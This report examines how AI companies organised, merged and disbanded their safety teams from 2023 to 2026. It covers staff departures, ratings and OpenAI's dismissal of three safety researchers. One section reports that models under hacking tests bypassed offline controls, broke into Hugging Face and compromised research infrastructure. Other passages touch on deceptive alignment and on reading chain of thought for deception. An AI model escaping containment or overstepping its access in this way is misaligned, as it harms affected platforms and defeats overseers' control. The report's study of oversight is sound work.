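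A lab can have a high ratio and still lose many people. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and one hires 220 and loses 10 while the other hires 2,200 and loses 100, both have a ratio of 22, but the second has lost ten times as many people. Anthropic's high figure therefore partly reflects how fast it was growing. The ratios also combine safety researchers with everyone else in these jobs, and they don't distinguish five colleagues who move together from five strangers who happen to choose the same lab. The evidence from analysts and inventors suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

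The counts also don't show why people moved. Fortune (2025) listed several attractions of Anthropic, including flexible work, clear career paths, the popularity of its Claude models with developers and its commitment to safety. The counts may therefore combine engineers who joined for the flexible hours with safety researchers such as Leike.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks 150,000 computer science researchers and finds a major shift of AI talent toward top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. It uses acceptance decisions at a leading AI conference to help separate the effect of a publication from its authors' talent. The data end just before former OpenAI employees launched Anthropic in 2021, so they don't cover competition between the two labs.

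## Safety teams at Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic, 2023 to August 2026

Microsoft and Meta both broke up teams that worked on AI's risks before OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. Microsoft eliminated one about four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment, and Meta dispersed another about four months after the announcement. But those teams dealt mainly with present-day harms, such as an image generator that copies a living artist's style, while Superalignment worked on catastrophic risks. This difference matters for judging whether OpenAI is typical, because companies have more immediate reasons to keep someone working on present-day harms.

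### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team peaked in 2020 at roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote its principles, and the Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. By 2022 it was studying the risks as Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products.

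That October, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others within the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told them that the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. But he said that the team was "evolving", not going away, and that more of the work would happen inside the product teams.

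On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members at a meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The cut was part of company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees.

Platformer had a recording of the October meeting, so this account is better supported than most stories about safety teams. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people putting its AI principles into practice across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That may well be true. The office remained, and Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks. Former employees thought the company had lost the link between the rules and the products. One said people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

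The team had limited influence even before it closed. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text. In tests, a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

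### Meta's two closures

In September 2022, a year before it broke up its better-known Responsible AI team, Meta closed a related team called Responsible Innovation. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the team in 2018 to help Facebook's product teams spot possible harms early. It had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. According to Fortune (2022), Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would get other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job.

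In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which worked on the safety of its AI products during development and after release. Most members moved to the nine-month-old Generative AI product division and others to AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year. The company referred to "most" and "some" members, so the number affected is uncertain.

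Meta said it wanted the team's members closer to the development of its core products, and that those joining Generative AI would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The trade magazine Computing called the move "semi-disbanding", but it was a dissolution because the team no longer existed as a unit.

Montgomery had given Microsoft's staff nearly the same reason, and OpenAI later used it too. The argument has merit, because a specialist who sits with the product team hears about a new feature while there is still time to change it, whereas a central group may not see it until it is almost finished. But the specialist then works for a manager whose job is to ship the product. At Microsoft, moving people into product teams also turned out to be a step toward closing the central team. Meta said what the reassigned staff were supposed to do, but its assurance is not evidence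 that they did it.

At least one person who had worked on responsible AI at Meta went to a university. David Evan Harris left Meta in 2023 and is now a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He comments publicly on the AI companies' products and was quoted in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

Meta's work on catastrophic risk seems to have developed separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to catastrophes. It also reported that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Silence from former Meta employees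 is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied, as was silence from former OpenAI employees before May 2024.

### Google DeepMind

Google's best-known conflict with researchers who studied AI's harms came before 2023. In 2020 the company fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had written a paper critical of large language models, and several leaders of her department left afterward, according to Platformer. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru studied present-day harms, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Google treats research on catastrophic risk.

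Google's AGI safety research grew after the company merged its two AI labs into Google DeepMind in 2023. The AGI Safety and Alignment team became the main group for this work. Its AGI Alignment subteam covers subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight, while its Frontier Safety subteam works on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had divided this work between two teams, Superalignment and Preparedness.

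By its own count, the DeepMind team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in total. In 2024 it could be counted as having 30 to 50 members, depending on who was included, not counting people working on the safety of current products. If the same growth rates apply to that range, the team had about 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated, also in August 2024, that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. DeepMind's group was then probably two to three times as large as OpenAI's. Both counts come from insiders who may have been biased, since DeepMind's team wanted to attract recruits and Kokotajlo was a critic of his former employer. Even allowing for a modest error in either count, DeepMind's group was clearly growing while OpenAI's was shrinking.

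In early 2025 the DeepMind team was still hiring. It told candidates that it was small compared with Google but set the whole company's approach to AGI safety through the framework. The team had also made the framework the first of its kind to address deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. A small team can have a lot of influence this way if the company follows the team's rules.

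Google DeepMind kept its safety specialists and added more, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented version 3.1 of the framework. The institute's reviewers could not tell, however, which body inside the company could stop a release over executives' objections. They recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

### xAI

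Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. Its AI safety team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that the team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

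Later that month, users began flooding the social network X with sexualized images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

It is hard to blame xAI's tiny safety team, whose main job was to prevent catastrophes. Safety staff at X, which belonged to the same company, had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, which shows that a company can lack basic institutional knowledge without ever dissolving a team.

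Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who had led both research and safety, left in February 2026, shortly after Musk merged the company with SpaceX, his rocket company. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six of the 12 founders gone and said the reasons were unclear. Ba thanked Musk in a friendly farewell. Musk said that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution".

The day after Ba's announcement, Musk reorganized xAI into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four areas is dedicated to safety, although one of them could include a safety group.

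Some former employees thought little of xAI's safety team was left to reorganize. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* included the quote "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Another widely repeated line, that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", appeared in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Both quotes trace back to reporting by The Verge that month and may come from the same person, so they don't corroborate each other. The claim of two or three staff is more useful because it is specific and has two sources.

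#### Devin Kim's lawsuit

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX. Kim had joined in 2024 and reached a leadership position within months. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

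In his suit, Kim blames Ba, who he says ignored Musk's expectation that xAI would test its models properly. The Decoder blames Musk, who, according to a former employee, regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Both accounts could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but few limits on what Grok said or drew. A court may establish some of the facts about Kim's dismissal. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

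Safety staff were a small part of a larger exodus. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left after the SpaceX deal, and that Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. With so many people leaving, it is hard to say how many of the safety staff left because of safety concerns.

After the scandal over sexualized images, xAI advertised new safety jobs. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, still found no sign of "a meaningful safety team". xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so the reviewers relied on public material and could have missed recent hires. They also objected that xAI had no procedure linking a failed safety test to the decision to release a model.

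New rules from xAI (2026), in force since June 30, partly address that objection. They require acceptable results on risk evaluations before public release and refer to "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. But it is unclear how many people xAI now employs to run the evaluations.

### Anthropic as a destination and a place people leave

Anthropic has gained the most from departures elsewhere, including five people who left OpenAI's safety and policy staff in 2024, but it has also lost people. Dylan Scandinaro went to OpenAI. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to "start something new", according to the trade publication VKTR. Mrinank Sharma's departure drew the most attention. He had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, which studied how to reduce risks from AI, since the team's launch.

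Sharma announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, and published his letter to colleagues on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

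Reporters disagreed about how much to infer from Sharma's letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took it to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. The article gave its own examples of compromise, including money from authoritarian governments and work with the US Department of Defense. NDTV called the post "rather cryptic" and noted that it followed the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Commentators who attributed Sharma's departure to a compromise on safety were speculating.

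Sharma's letter is good evidence that a senior researcher at Anthropic was uneasy about how the company lived up to its values, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had lowered any particular standard. His wider worries about the world, and his wish to write and study, may also have been reason enough to leave. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI was easier to check because other people could confirm or deny it.

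Tech Brew described Sharma's exit as part of a week of "loud quitting" by at least four senior people at three companies, and concluded that the people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns. The four it described don't fit that conclusion very well. Ba and Tony Wu left xAI with friendly messages, and Wu had led work on reasoning. Another was an OpenAI researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Only Sharma had both led safety work and given a reason connected with values.

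A company can weaken its safety commitments even while hiring more safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade among the nine companies it assessed, but criticized it for retreating in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy from earlier promises to pause development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous thresholds, some of them because competitors might not pause too.

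### How the companies compare

The table compares these cases with Superalignment. "Left the field" means stopped working on AI's risks. Moving to another company, a nonprofit or a university doesn't count.

| Team | Closed? | Did its work continue? | Did people leave the field? | Who was responsible afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Yes, May 2024 | In part, at OpenAI and Anthropic | A few | John Schulman, until August 2024 |
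| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Yes, March 2023 | In part; other groups remained | Unknown for the last seven or so | Office of Responsible AI, for the rules |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Yes, November 2023 | Meta said it would | Unknown for most | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | No, it grew through 2024 | Yes | Unclear | The team, for the framework; unclear who can stop a release |
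| xAI, AI safety | No announced closure | Unclear | Kim did not; unknown for others | Ba, until February 2026; then unnamed "risk owners" |
| Anthropic, safeguards research | No reported closure | Unclear | Sharma planned to | Unclear for the team |

OpenAI closed teams in much the same way as Microsoft and Meta, which also moved specialists into other groups, said the work would continue there, and gave closeness to the product as a reason. But OpenAI is the only one of these companies known to have shut down a substantial team for catastrophic risks, and it did so while Google DeepMind was enlarging its own and Anthropic was hiring OpenAI's researchers. xAI is a doubtful case because it had so little to close.

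Publicity may explain part of the contrast. OpenAI launched Superalignment as a named team with two famous leaders and a deadline, so reporters covered its end. A company as large as Google can move a dozen safety researchers between departments without press coverage. The DeepMind growth figures stop in 2024, so they don't cover any later losses. But a quiet reorganization at Google would hardly explain why its team nearly doubled while OpenAI's shrank.

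Few of the people who can be traced left the field. Harris and Kim, like Miles Brundage, still work on AI's risks from outside the companies. The clearest exception is Sharma, who planned to study poetry and came from the company with the best reputation for safety. The roughly seven people Microsoft laid off in 2023 may have had a harder time than researchers who left by choice. They are the hardest to trace because none of them published a farewell letter that made the news.

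Among the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, only Anthropic's documents a post similar to an executive risk officer, and seven give internal auditors no role. A company without such an officer can close a safety team and have nobody left whose job is to object.

Outside ratings may not reflect the closure of a safety team. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control, two years after the company disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic also received a D+, and Google DeepMind received a D. OpenAI's remaining researchers may have made up for the loss, or the grades may be too coarse to reflect it, since they also count a company's strategy, its monitoring of its own models and its support for outside research.

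## OpenAI's safety reorganizations, February to August 2026

Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had recently disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, whom Sam Altman had chosen to lead the team in September 2024, became the company's "chief futurist". In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who was also responsible for research. In August, it denied a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team.

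### What the Mission Alignment team did

The team's name suggested technical alignment research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* called it an apparent successor.

OpenAI and Achiam described a different job. In a biography for an online event that month, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Achiam supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Achiam told the audience he had focused on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and which new kinds of risk existing safety frameworks might not cover. The work on new risks was a kind of safety research, but it was closer to policy analysis than to Superalignment's experiments on training and supervising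 models.

The confusion is understandable because Achiam had been a technical safety researcher. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and, by his own account, gradually came to think that algorithms could not answer some safety questions, because society has to negotiate which risks it will accept.

Mission Alignment was closer to a successor to AGI Readiness, because Miles Brundage had passed some of that team's projects to Achiam in October 2024. Mia Glaese separately led technical alignment research, and she still held the title of head of alignment in July 2026, five months after Mission Alignment closed. OpenAI had set up the Preparedness team in 2023, before Mission Alignment, although CTech, an Israeli technology news site, listed Mission Alignment among Preparedness's predecessors.

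Some of the team's work continued under Achiam's new title. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam wrote that he and Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the government, would study how the world will change in response to AI. The same newsletter presented a paper on international security in which the two men and OpenAI colleagues argue that the unusually wide uncertainty about AI's effects is itself a source of strategic risk. Achiam hoped to publish an explainer about every two weeks, but he resigned after five months. It is less clear what happened to his former team members' projects.

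In the same month that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left that post 11 months earlier.

### The July merger

On July 10, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired on a staff memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, took over his role on an interim basis, under Glaese.

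Chen explained in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen gave a somewhat different reason, that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The merger could help with coordination. Suppose a research manager wants to launch a model on Friday and a safety manager wants another week of tests. If they report to different executives, the disagreement may have to go to the top of the company, but if they both work under Glaese, Glaese can settle it. That is quicker, but senior executives may hear about fewer disagreements.

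OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week as the merger and, according to Zeff, acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. Someone who trusts the company could see this as a good reason to involve safety staff earlier in training, while a critic could reply that it was a bad time to make them less independent.

Safety Systems kept its own head, though only an interim one, so it was not dissolved. The Next Web counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

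Reports differ on whether the merger came before Heidecke's decision to leave. Zeff wrote that Heidecke left after the reorganization, while The Next Web wrote that the reorganization came after he left. If Zeff is right, Heidecke may have left because of the merger, but neither article gives his own explanation. He had worked on alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, a way to train models by scoring their answers against written rules. Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI, which should have made the handover easier than bringing in an outsider.

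### Four departures in about five weeks

Heidecke was one of four people whose exits from safety or ethics posts became public between early July and mid-August.

| Name | Role at OpenAI | Joined | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, former head of Mission Alignment | 2017 | Told colleagues in July |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2021 | Told staff in July |
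| Sandhini Agarwal | Had led AI safety teams | About 2020 | Left in July |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | August 2025 | Reported in August |

They had worked at OpenAI for a combined total of about 21 years, including nine for Achiam. Agarwal had also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership rotates every year, so someone else may have held the post by July 2026.

Bakalar had been at OpenAI for the shortest time but may have been the hardest to replace. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* described Bakalar as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Unlike the head of a large team, a specialist who works alone may leave behind no colleagues who know how to do the work.

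The four people's reasons are mostly unknown. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the company's recent personnel changes more to strategy than to the usual competition for AI talent. One source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But the article mainly covered business executives, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and the source did not single out anyone who worked on safety.

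Senior people were leaving throughout OpenAI. The Next Web cited a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left by mid-August. Four exits from safety and ethics posts therefore do not show that safety staff were leaving at an unusual rate. Tom's Guide also warned that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence connecting the decisions to leave.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

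On August 17 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Dent, this was part of a "streamlining" process. OpenAI denied the report the next day. It gave identical statements to The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), so the two articles count as one denial.

| Question | Financial Times account | OpenAI's statement |
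|---|---|---|
| Who handles the risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with biological and cyber risks assigned separately | Separate leads for cyber, for biological and chemical, and for AI self-improvement risks |
| Who oversees them all? | Not named | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes |

The two accounts agree on almost everything an outsider could check, but they differ on whether the separate leads and their staff still make up one team.

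If a team needs its own lead and remit, the Financial Times seems to have the better case. Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness, and OpenAI named no successor in its statement. It put only Jain above all three subjects, and Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety. OpenAI could easily answer this by naming a head of Preparedness or describing work that the three groups still do together. If the same people are running the same tests with the same tools, the company may have lost little knowledge, whatever it calls the arrangement.

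OpenAI's statement weakens The Next Web's criticism that people in the teams shipping the product now made decisions about catastrophic risk. If the three leads report to Jain, their immediate boss is responsible for safety, not for a product. Assuming Jain still reports to Glaese, as in July, Glaese is the first person above them known to be responsible for both safety and research. The new structure therefore seems partly separate and partly embedded.

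In April 2025, a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* described OpenAI's preparedness work as shared among several teams. OpenAI then hired Scandinaro to lead that work, but divided the responsibility again less than six months later.

Altman had announced Scandinaro's hiring on X, saying the new head would "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, published in July while Scandinaro was still in the post. He now studies the implications of AI that improves itself, which The Next Web called a narrower but probably harder job. He may be the self-improvement lead OpenAI mentioned, but the company's statement named only Jain.

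Scandinaro was the fourth executive in about three years to lead Preparedness and then leave that role. As a new head, he had only about five months to learn which tests he could trust and which colleagues would listen to a warning.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and The Next Web noted that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. There is no evidence that he considered Preparedness a side quest. Splitting up the team would have saved little money, since nobody appears to have lost a job, but it might have made decisions faster.

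Jan Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of building shiny products, much as he had written when he resigned. He knows how the company treated his own team, but he had left more than two years earlier and works for its main rival.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra model

The reported end of Preparedness came soon after one of the most serious safety failures OpenAI had disclosed. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them offline and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

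OpenAI closed Preparedness at the end of July, after the break-in, so the closure can't have caused it. The July merger is also an unlikely cause, because a new reporting line would hardly change the security of a test environment within days. OpenAI dates the incident to July, but The Next Web wrote that the breakout had run for months before anyone caught it. If The Next Web is right, the incident began before the merger.

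The break-in also does not show that the old structure worked, since the Preparedness team still existed and did not prevent it. The team's job included testing models for dangerous hacking skills, so the failure may have counted against it inside the company. Or OpenAI may have planned the reorganization long before the break-in. The company has not publicly connected the two.

Experts soon disagreed about how serious the model's abilities were. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 a "High" cybersecurity risk, one level below "Critical", at which its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article said one possible reason was that a model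 might first have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one giving an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

A team's structure could affect the decision here, because someone has to judge whether a model has met the written rule, and the company may lose months of work if it has. A reorganization can change who argues for the stricter reading even if the rule stays the same.

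Accounts of the Astra slowdown in early August differ on whether the model's hacking skills had reached the critical threshold. The Next Web wrote that they had, but Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and considered stricter limits on who could use the model's most powerful abilities.

The slowdown of Astra is weak evidence that safety still worked after the reorganization, because it came only days later. Tests of a model's hacking skills usually take longer than that to plan and run, so members of the old team may have done much of the work. OpenAI also had reason to be careful after July. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reported that the company had frozen or slowed some research after the break-in and strengthened its monitoring. Executives who had just dealt with that failure might have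 slowed Astra under any structure.

### Separate teams or embedded safety staff

People who favor embedding safety specialists in the teams that build models usually argue first that the specialists can catch problems earlier. If a model learns early in training to hide its mistakes, a specialist who works with the training team might notice within days and change the training data. A separate team that receives the model shortly before launch can recommend a delay or ask for a filter, but by then retraining the model is much more expensive.

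Embedding may also improve relations between colleagues. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders resigned in 2024, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought separating that team from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic. Their concern was long-term alignment research, not tests that can delay a launch, so their argument applies less directly to Preparedness. The Next Web wrote that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organizations have moved specialists closer to engineers for this reason.

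The main argument for a separate team is that its members don't answer to the people who want to ship the model. An embedded specialist who wants another month of testing may have to ask the same manager who promised the launch date and decides on promotions. Even if the manager never threatens anyone, a specialist who has lost the same argument three times may stop raising it.

A separate team can also compare risks across subjects. The Hugging Face break-in combined hacking with misaligned behavior, since the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. A cybersecurity lead might reasonably leave the misaligned behavior to alignment researchers, who might see the break-in as a cybersecurity problem. Jain can still connect the two, but also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

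When one team is responsible for a judgment, regulators and colleagues also know whom to ask if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI has named Jain but not the leads for each risk.

A company could combine the two approaches by embedding specialists to fix problems during training and having a separate group review the finished model. OpenAI still has part of this arrangement, because the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee sit above the testers. But their independence helps less if the testers are reluctant to speak. After OpenAI dismissed the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, they sent both bodies a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they worried that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

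#### What evidence would decide it

Launch delays alone would be a poor measure of whether embedding safety staff works. If OpenAI delayed fewer models after July 2026, embedded staff might be fixing problems earlier, or they might have stopped objecting. Counting the serious problems that appear only after launch would help distinguish these explanations, since that number should fall if staff are fixing problems earlier and rise if they have stopped objecting. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the models, because a more capable model can do more damage under the same safety process.

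Better evidence would come from the company's records of individual concerns. For each concern, an investigator would want to know when someone first raised it, whether that person worked with the training team or outside it, who made the decision, and whether the model changed as a result. OpenAI could then compare the period before Scandinaro arrived, his five months in charge and the period since. This would avoid the problem of differences between companies, though five months might include only one or two major launches.

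OpenAI has published one relevant case, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), which describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned. The case favors having safety staff close to a model while people use it, because a review that relied only on the earlier tests would have missed the failures. But the post's summary doesn't identify who noticed the failures or who ordered the pause, which are the most important details for deciding how to organize safety staff.

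The Next Web proposed watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. That would be a fair test of the company's openness but a weaker guide to how safety staff should be organized, because outsiders would never hear about a pause that a manager had refused.

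## Dismissals, resignations and the dispute over staying, August to October 2026

Between late August and early October 2026, at least six people left Anthropic or OpenAI and then publicly criticized how AI companies handle risk. Three resigned, and OpenAI dismissed the other three. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists, urged safety-minded people still at the leading labs to leave too.

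### Two resignations at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was not on a safety team, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced a thread in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to build it first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

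Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. He left after four months at Anthropic, before any of his equity vested, so leaving then cost him money.

His thread drew more than 125 million views. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left with similar warnings, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from present models low.

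Joe Benton left about ten days before Coxon, and his departure was a more direct loss to safety research. He had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which worked on one of the subjects Jan Leike had brought from Superalignment. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

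Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, which reported Benton's former title, confused the two men and attributed Coxon's career and some of Coxon's words to Benton.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was on the safety team, and the other two worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

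All three had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about this method, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A model can also do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which may improve performance but leaves people less to read.

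In September an article reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design of this kind. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that the staff found some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

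OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their open letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The research leaders also denied that OpenAI had fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

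The three deny leaking anything, and each gives a different account of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts.

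Wang said OpenAI cited her access to a manager's email as the reason for her dismissal. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, she said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she asked it to remove it when the work was done. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and immediately told the manager. Her account fits OpenAI's first statement, which mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it. OpenAI may therefore have dismissed the three for different reasons, although it announced the dismissals together.

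#### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule each of them broke. It is also unknown whether any of them was a source for the article about Astra. The three say they never received a written explanation.

The disappearing messages don't show whether the researchers leaked anything. Many people who care about privacy use such messages routinely, but they also erase a record that could have answered the question. OpenAI has good reasons not to describe a secret in public or discuss former employees' conduct, but it could name the rules it believes they broke without revealing the secret.

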